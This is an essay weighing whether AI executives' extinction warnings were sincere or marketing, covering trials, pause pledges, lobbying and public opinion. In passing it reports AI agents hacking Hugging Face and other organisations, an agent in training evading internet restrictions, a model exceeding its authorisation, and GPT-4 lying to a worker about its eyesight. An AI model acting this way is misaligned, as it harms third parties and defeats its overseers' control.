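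On 12 May, Altman told the jury that he had given $3.75 million to OpenAI when it was a young nonprofit, and that he holds no direct shares in it, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm because it could not otherwise raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. Musk's lawyers pointed out that Altman has large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion.

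If money had been Altman's main aim, he would probably have taken shares in OpenAI long ago. But going without them does not show that he fears human extinction, because he could have done so while seeking power or fame.

The testimony about Altman's honesty did him more harm. Former board members said they had dismissed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Murati testified that he did not always tell the truth. In 2015 Altman had proposed a board that could stop OpenAI from releasing dangerous technology, but by 2023 OpenAI's board members felt that he would not let them oversee him.

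The trial could not settle whether Altman believed his warnings of 2023. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reports that she cut off Musk's lawyer when he said that AI might kill everyone. Before the trial, a defence lawyer had tried to keep out an estimate by Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, that the risk was 1 to 3 percent a year. Local News Matters reports that the lawyer called the figure unscientific and thought it might make jurors fear for their families. Altman had himself signed the extinction statement, but defence lawyers routinely object to evidence that might frighten a jury.

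On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It took less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict therefore neither supports nor refutes Musk's claim that Altman only pretended to share his fears.

### Whether a believer would build it

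Many people cannot take the warnings seriously because they think Altman, Amodei and Hassabis would stop building AI if they believed it might kill everyone. They reason that someone who believed his factory might blow up the city would close it.

The usual defense of building AI while warning about it is that stopping would not help if a more careless company went ahead. Altman made this argument in his May 2015 email, before he had an AI company to defend. He thought AI would be built whatever he did, so the remaining question was who would build it first.

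The reply is correct only under certain conditions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless laboratory finishes first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If a careful laboratory joins a careless one and has a 30 percent chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 20 percent to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10, or 17 percent.

But the newcomer also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If the extra competition adds 2 percentage points to the risk at both laboratories, the total is 19 percent and joining still helps a little. If it adds 5 points, the total is 22 percent and the newcomer has made things worse. These numbers are only illustrative. The general condition is:

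chance of getting there first × how much safer the newcomer is > risk added by the extra competition

A founder has to estimate all three quantities himself, and he has an interest in estimating each in his own favor. Altman thought he would be more careful than Google, and Amodei thought he would be more careful than Altman. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, founded xAI in 2023 to compete with both. They cannot all have been the most careful. Gonzalez Rogers also said that Musk was creating a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

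The founders' emails also suggest that the added risk was real. Musk had wanted OpenAI to be a safer alternative to Google. But in December 2016, a year after helping to found it, he wrote to colleagues that making it a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, because DeepMind was moving fast and a nonprofit had less "sense of urgency".

A sincere person can overestimate his own virtue, so none of this shows that the argument is an excuse. Situations in which the argument gives no reason to hurry help distinguish sincerity from excuse-making, because a person making excuses will find each time that the moment is wrong. A company that is well ahead can slow down without letting a careless competitor win. A founder who builds AI only because others will should welcome rules that would stop everyone at once. He should also be able to say in advance what would make him stop, and then stop if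 it happens.

OpenAI was well ahead in early 2023, and its conduct was mixed. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But during the six months of testing GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google and started the fastest race the industry had seen. If Altman mainly wanted to keep careless competitors from hurrying, releasing ChatGPT was a serious mistake.

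### Changes of tone after 2023

Altman began to sound more cheerful in November 2023, when he said he did not expect humanity to go extinct. In January 2024 he told an audience at Davos that AGI would "change the world much less than we all think". He still acknowledged the danger in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the first task was to make sure AI systems do what people really want over the long term. But the essay's overall message was that life would go on and become much richer, whereas in 2015 he had written that such an outcome was not the default.

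He may have changed his mind for good reasons. The machine he feared in 2015 would have pursued a single goal by unpredictable means, while GPT-4 mostly did what people asked, and millions of people had used it without a disaster. But the change also suited OpenAI, which by then was selling to cautious companies and had less need to convince anyone that AI was powerful.

OpenAI's use of computing power suggests that more than Altman's tone had changed. In July 2023, five weeks after he signed the extinction statement, the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team to work out how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised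 computing power. OpenAI had made the commitment voluntarily, and apparently broke it when it needed the computers for products.

Amodei's tone varied more than it softened. In late 2024 he sounded optimistic and said he did not want to slow down, but in September 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, the top of the range he had given two years earlier. By then Anthropic was selling Claude to large companies, and it is not obvious that such a figure would help sales. On this point Amodei behaved more like someone who believed his own warnings than Altman did.

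### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A promise like this could distinguish a believer from someone making excuses, because the company stated in advance what would make it stop.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

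The new position is logically consistent, because a pause by the company in second place achieves little if careless competitors will build the technology anyway. But Amodei could have made the same argument in September 2023, when OpenAI was further ahead of Anthropic than it was in 2026. The difference in 2026 was the cost of keeping the promise. In 2023 no model was close to requiring a pause, and the promise earned Anthropic a reputation for care at almost no cost. By 2026 its models were far more capable, competition was fierce, and the promise might have cost it billions of dollars.

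An honest person can make a promise without thinking through what keeping it will require. Still, the episode should make people trust AI companies' promises less, even when the founders seem sincere.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both companies paused some of their work after all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face's computers during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, on 3 September.

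OpenAI was therefore delayed by a few weeks, and it stopped because an incident forced it to. A company unconcerned about the risk of extinction would also have stopped to find out why its software was breaking into other people's computers, if only for legal reasons.

OpenAI gave up more in its second pause. On 20 September an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

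Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). It was an awkward time to withdraw a product because OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion. But a senator was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless even for a purely commercial company. The decision is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI takes accidents seriously, but weak evidence about what Altman thinks of extinction.

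Anthropic's pause also followed an accident. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

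On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whether or not other companies did. Altman said he agreed and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

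Anthropic takes some risk by accepting evaluators on its premises, since they could embarrass the company and might leak its secrets. But their presence alone does not slow AI development. The steps that would slow it depend on other companies and governments, and ten days after the essay Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which went to the top of a widely used ranking of AI models. The release is consistent with Amodei's argument about careless competitors, but also with a company that likes the idea of caution and is unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires.

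The essay's timing is ambiguous too. It came after months of accidents, including some of Anthropic's own, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so Amodei was under some pressure to say something. But nobody forced him to ask for a slowdown, and Mark Zuckerberg responded to the same events by implying that the industry did not need one.

### A judgement on each leader

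Altman probably believed in 2015 that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. He said so before he had an AI company, he had discussed it with people who studied the subject, and the claim that he made it up for Musk rests mainly on Musk's word. He probably still thought it was possible in 2023, so it is fair to call his signature on the extinction statement sincere. There is much less evidence that the belief governed his decisions. He promised computing power for safety that OpenAI apparently did not provide, he resisted a board whose purpose was to restrain him, and his alarm faded as his company grew. The pauses of 2026 came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into someone else's systems.

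The case for Amodei's sincerity is the strongest of the three. He worked on AI safety before it was popular, voluntarily held back a product in 2022, and kept giving alarming estimates when he had corporate customers to reassure. The weak point is his confidence that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of the race. Acting on that belief has made him a billionaire, the belief is very hard to test, and it led him to give up the one promise that would have obliged Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did. He may be right, but self-interest is most likely to have influenced him here.

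Hassabis is the hardest to judge because he has had fewer chances to act alone. Legg's statements show that DeepMind's founders discussed extinction from the start, and Hassabis seems to have held much the same view for over a decade. He and his co-founders insisted on an ethics board when they sold the company, and they spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that those talks had failed, and Hassabis stayed. The founders had also obtained a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its general pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He probably believes what he signed in 2023, but he has repeatedly accepted Google's terms when they conflicted with the safeguards he wanted.

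## Advertising the power of the product

Many critics think the warnings of 2023 worked as advertising, whether or not the speakers believed them. They reason that a weak technology could not do much harm, so people who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it must be powerful. In their view, this attracts customers, investors and engineers.

This assumes that danger suggests usefulness, and sometimes it does. If a company warns that criminals could use its software to break into banks, a bank may want the same software to find its own weak points. But a manufacturer's warning that a car's brakes may fail doesn't make the car more appealing. Warnings about AI can resemble either case. A warning that people may misuse AI implies that it does what its users ask, while a warning that it may escape human control implies that it might not, which gives customers a reason to avoid it.

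The extinction statement was also about AI in general, and largely about AI that did not exist yet. It gave office managers little reason to buy ChatGPT subscriptions, though it might have persuaded investors that OpenAI would one day be enormous.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and magnifies promoters' claims about a technology's power. He complained that such critics took the future promised in start-ups' press releases and described it as a nightmare.

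Vinsel's targets were mostly outsiders. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, had claimed in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that technology designers could give two billion people thoughts they did not intend to have. Vinsel objected that Harris offered no evidence for this, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She also cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about disinformation helped Facebook sell advertising, because advertisers would want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

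Facebook's share price fell in 2018 after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data to influence elections, but it recovered within a year. A Financial Times column, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea* (2024), argues that a reputation for swaying elections made Facebook sound more impressive, although little evidence shows that the data swayed voters. The recovery shows that the scandal did not ruin Facebook, but not that it helped. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Facebook's advertisers were paying to influence other people, whereas a company that buys AI brings it into its own business.

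Some writers now apply Vinsel's word to the executives themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that serves to promote a technology's power. Vinsel's definition did not require that purpose, so under it an academic who hates Facebook or an executive who is sincerely worried can produce criti-hype by accident.

### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI learned early how much attention a warning could attract. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-2 had learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and releasing a much smaller one instead.

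OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so many articles about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* concedes that embargoes are a normal way to announce research, but argues that GPT-2 was an ordinary improvement, achieved with more computers and data, and that the headlines should have been correspondingly dull.

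Other people thought OpenAI was right to withhold its full language model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider how people might misuse their releases.

OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the delays gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each version. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use by August. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers believed GPT-2's news articles nearly as often as real ones from the New York Times.

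Critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that nothing happened after the release except that people became more curious about OpenAI. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible, and a cautious release is meant to prevent it. Still, the company had presented a speculative danger to the press in a way that was bound to produce frightening headlines.

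OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, but it created its for-profit arm the next month and received Microsoft's first $1 billion in July. The publicity may have helped, although Microsoft's engineers could judge the technology for themselves. The episode does show that by 2023 OpenAI's leaders knew how much attention a company could get by calling its own work dangerous.

### Merchant's column and the reactions to the statement

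Brian Merchant's column *Afraid of AI?* appeared in the Los Angeles Times on 31 March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4. Altman had just told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how worried he was about something he was selling.

Merchant thought the alarm had two commercial benefits. It made ordinary people want to try ChatGPT, and it could frighten large companies into buying AI. He thought OpenAI's future depended on those companies, because ordinary users would never bring in much money. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared their competitors would do it first. Similarly, a company that believes AI is about to transform its industry may buy it before finding out whether it is useful.

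This is a plausible account of why companies buy new technology, but it depends on their fear of falling behind. Merchant's best example is a paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers, which estimated that language models could affect at least half of the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. That estimate gives managers a reason to buy OpenAI's products, but a warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't obviously do the same.

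Merchant also wrote that if OpenAI were truly worried, it would not have let Microsoft put its model into a search engine that billions of people could use. Altman's answer was that OpenAI needed to release AI early so that it could make its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low.

Merchant was less sure of OpenAI's intentions than his headline suggests. Three weeks later, he told Hendrix (2023) in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* that he did not know whether the strategy was fully conscious. He described a feedback loop in which executives make an apocalyptic remark, get another round of news coverage and learn from the result. Hendrix objected that OpenAI had published far more about the dangers of its products than social media companies had before Congress sent them subpoenas, and that this was surely what people wanted from technology companies. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit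 for that, but asked why its claims had become most apocalyptic just when it stood to make the most money and had stopped disclosing how its models worked.

The timing of the warnings is suspicious, but it is consistent with both marketing and sincere belief. OpenAI stood to make money in 2023 because its models had become much better, and that improvement also gave people who were already worried about AI more reason to worry.

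A complaint about GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's risks and failures, is harder to answer. The card includes an account of how GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card leaves out the testers' prompts and interventions. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. Quanta suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". OpenAI may only have summarised the test carelessly, but the error did make its product look more impressive.

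When the extinction statement came out in May, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, but added that most of them meant well. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people".

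Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a more careful argument in Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely afraid, but he thought market forces had also helped produce the statement. He argued that talking about a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than fixing biased or error-prone products, and that convincing the public AI could end human existence makes the work of AI scientists seem important. In the near term, he wrote, businesses, agencies and teachers would fear being left behind. He expected governments to react the same way, with American officials concluding that China must not get such a powerful technology first.

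Calo supplies the step missing from Merchant's argument. Someone who hears that AI could destroy the world may conclude that it will at least change their industry, and so buy it. People might reason this way, but the claim needs evidence, and the evidence is different for customers, investors and recruits.

### Customers

ChatGPT became popular too early for the warnings to have caused much of its success. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, the month Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us". It was free, so people could find out what it did by trying it.

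The companies' paid advertising is a better guide to what they think customers want to hear. The media scholar Michael Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. His *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) describes commercials in which AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* describes a promotional email suggesting that ChatGPT could draft a kind message to reschedule a meeting. If talk of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect some hint of it in the messages the companies control.

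Serazio nevertheless thinks the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. He argues that people will only let AI into every part of their lives if they think it is extremely good, and that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation will seem able to answer their emails. A warning in the news may also persuade people because it does not look like an advertisement. Olson mentions research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting the weaknesses of an argument can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. However, that research is about arguments, and admitting a weakness in an argument is rather different from telling customers that a product might kill them.

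Merchant, Calo, Weiss-Blatt and Olson cite no experiment testing whether customers who hear a warning about AI are more likely to want to buy it than customers who don't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published related experiments in 2025, with about 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, without becoming less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether warnings affect sales, but they are evidence against the common claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

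Exaggeration can also hurt the seller. The Financial Times column argued in 2024 that people had heard so often about AI's terrifying power that the first AI gadgets were bound to disappoint them. One of these, a $699 clip-on device from the start-up Humane, was then getting more returns than purchases.

### Investors

The advertising explanation is more plausible for investors, who invest in a company's future and don't need a product that works today. Weiss-Blatt argues that the prospect of superintelligence attracts them much as the prospect of mass persuasion attracted Facebook's advertisers, though she offers no evidence about any particular investor. Marx (2026) similarly claims in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors.

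In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on the slides Anthropic was using to raise money from investors. Anthropic said it needed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

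Anthropic was evidently able to promise investors enormous power in its pitch deck without frightening them, so it had less need to hint at that power by warning about extinction. But the deck also reflects badly on Anthropic, because its leaders were telling investors that the winners of the race to build AI would be impossible to catch while worrying publicly about that race.

The large deals of 2023 do not clearly follow from the warnings either. Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January, and the talks must have been well advanced before Altman made his "lights out" remark. Anthropic announced its $450 million funding round a week before the extinction statement. It already had a reputation for caution, which may have appealed to some investors. Hendrix suggested that a company could use such a reputation to raise money, by arguing that it needs capital to develop a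 dangerous technology safely and can be trusted to do so. The warnings helped companies seem both responsible and powerful, as that argument requires.

How investors reacted to the warnings is mostly unknown. Finding out would require asking them or publishing more of the documents they saw. But investors in the larger technology companies, whose leaders mostly played down the danger, evidently did not need such warnings to persuade them to invest.

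### Recruits

In 2023, a few hundred researchers could build the best models, and companies competed fiercely for them, so a warning that attracted even a handful could have been very valuable to a company.

Some prominent researchers gave safety as their reason for changing jobs. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it had neglected safety, and joined Anthropic to continue his safety work. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to focus on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend.

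Anthropic's concern about catastrophe therefore probably did help it recruit. But Leike and Schulman had helped build the technology and already knew how powerful it was. They wanted an employer that took the danger seriously, whereas the critics' idea is that danger makes the technology look impressive. We also can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from this benefit, because an honest company that feared AI would want to hire people who shared its fear.

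Such recruits can become a liability if they decide that the company isn't living up to its warnings. Leike's resignation embarrassed OpenAI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

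### The cost of frightening people

By 2026 AI was unpopular in the United States. Fast Company cites a March NBC poll in which 57 percent said the risks outweighed the benefits, and Pew Research Center surveys that found more concern than excitement. Someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. The Fast Company writer wonders whether it is good brand strategy for executives to keep telling customers how the technology might ruin their lives. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes the same executives as baffled that the public believed them.

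The warnings are only one possible cause of AI's unpopularity. Axios points out that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Fast Company mentions Quinnipiac University surveys in which opinions of AI got worse even as more people used it, so the unpopularity had not yet driven customers away.

The warnings may hurt the companies more politically. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, the technology OpenAI most wants to build. Anthropic's warnings have also made it enemies on the right, including David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who accused it in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators.

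These drawbacks are evidence against the idea that warning of extinction was an obviously clever way to sell AI. But they are weaker evidence of what executives expected in 2023, when AI companies were fashionable and senators were asking Altman for advice.

### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, which could use it to repair their software before criminals had anything similar. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company reports that OpenAI soon afterwards released its own security tool and restricted access to it.

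Altman had faced the same charge since 2023, so he understood it well. He was also a competitor with an interest in making Anthropic's model sound less impressive. OpenAI restricted its own tool too, which suggests that it found the underlying worry reasonable or had noticed how well the restriction worked for Anthropic.

Olson noted that it was hard to tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating without access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, did have access. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The test shows that Anthropic had not invented the danger, though not that Mythos could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders. In May, the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' alarming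 statements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). By then, the institute had substantiated much of the claim, at least for Mythos.

The announcement was still good publicity. Anthropic promoted it with a polished video while preparing to sell shares to the public. The warning was both accurate and profitable because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair it and to the people who attack it. Any honest description of the danger would also have described something every large company would want.

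OpenAI had much less evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. Both announcements attracted attention, so only tests of the models could show which warning was accurate.

The accuracy of the Mythos warning is not evidence for the extinction statement. The institute could measure whether a model completes an attack, but nobody can run a comparable test of whether future AI will kill everyone. An extinction warning also gives customers much less reason to buy, since no company wants a system its makers cannot control.

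### The Hubinger post

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then backed him publicly. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

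Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Serazio argues that the warnings that month were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

Hubinger most likely meant what he wrote. His post would have been an odd advertisement, since he was supporting a man who had just resigned in protest and telling potential shareholders that the company did not know how to control what it was trying to build. Anthropic's lawyers are also unlikely to have welcomed it, because American securities rules discourage companies from stirring up interest just before a share sale. Hubinger had been writing about how AI might deceive its makers since 2019, two years before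 Anthropic existed.

Some investors may still have found it exciting. If the share sale succeeds, critics will probably say that fear helped sell the shares, but investors had plenty of other reasons to want them, including Anthropic's very fast sales growth.

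## Steering regulation

Executives who warn of catastrophe might gain three things from lawmakers. They might get rules that cover future systems but not their current products. They might get the form of regulation they prefer, such as voluntary commitments, or one national law in place of many state laws. They might also earn a reputation for candour, so that officials trust them on other subjects.

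Proposals that exempt current products, and lobbying against rules that cover them, would not be enough to show that executives were protecting those products, because a person who sincerely fears superintelligence will also care more about future systems than about today's chatbots. A better test is how executives respond when legislators write a rule for future systems. A sincere executive should mostly welcome it, while one who only wanted to protect his products will find reasons to oppose it.

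The amendments a company requests are evidence of the form of regulation it prefers, though it may have honest reasons for requesting them. A gain in reputation is the hardest to prove. The best evidence would be private messages about it, or officials admitting that they accepted a company's claims without the proof they would normally have asked for.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for in 2023

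At the Senate hearing of 16 May, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

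Few American software companies have faced such strict regulation. Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

But Altman did not want the licences to apply to anything OpenAI was selling, including GPT-4. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how licensing could cope with such a vast technology, he answered that he wasn't thinking of what current models could do. He wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, which he said might take a long time to develop.

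He did make some suggestions about current products, saying that AI-generated images should be labeled, that people should be able to keep their personal data out of training, and that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm. He was vaguer when a rule might have cost OpenAI money. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train models on musicians' songs without their consent, he replied that OpenAI was still talking to artists about what they wanted.

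Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job, and OpenAI offered to recommend other people. Kennedy had invited the offer, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had planned to influence the appointment. But people who worry about regulatory capture fear this kind of involvement, where a company helps choose the officials who will decide whether it gets a licence.

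Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international agency. The agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies released their systems. The three men also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year.

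Under the heading "What's not in scope", they argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. They thought the risks of current systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and wrote that applying similar standards to these systems would water down the focus on superintelligence. They also wanted individual countries, rather than the agency, to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

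Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee in July that current harms were "certainly important". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the dangers into three periods. Bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biological weapons. Later, people might lose control of AI altogether. He concentrated on the two-to-three-year danger because he thought the distant one was too abstract to make policy about, and he wrote that it might be best to practise on more imminent risks.

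He wanted Congress to require safety tests during a model's development and before its release, and to forbid the release of models that failed. Biological, cyber and radiological dangers would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. He warned that such standards might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development" and said the slowdown might be necessary.

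Amodei's proposal would therefore have protected current products less than Altman's. Anthropic had released Claude 2 that month and would soon have had to put its successor through the tests. However, Amodei suggested that the tests be overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no tradition of punishing companies. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

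Both men took little risk in asking for strict laws, because Congress was unlikely to pass any. On the day of Altman's hearing, O'Brien (2023) noted in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules in Washington. He added that Altman and other industry leaders had welcomed oversight but cautioned against rules they considered heavy-handed. In Europe, however, lawmakers were already writing binding rules.

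### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Companies whose systems count as "high risk" must meet demanding requirements on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Some 2022 drafts would have treated general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, as high risk whatever people used them for.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. An official with knowledge of the discussions told Perrigo that OpenAI did not say what good regulation would look like.

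In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with more detailed requests. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that a company could use AI to draft a job description, or a teacher to draft exam questions, without falling into the strictest category. One request, which had an obvious safety justification, was to let developers fix a dangerous fault quickly, without first waiting for officials to complete a long assessment.

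The European Parliament approved its version of the law on 14 June 2023. That version left out the amendment OpenAI disliked and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead, it gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties: assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

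OpenAI's influence on the result is uncertain, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI told Time that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures and asked politicians for regulation, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. The paper supports him, because it described OpenAI's precautions at length and seemed to offer them as a reason for lighter regulation.

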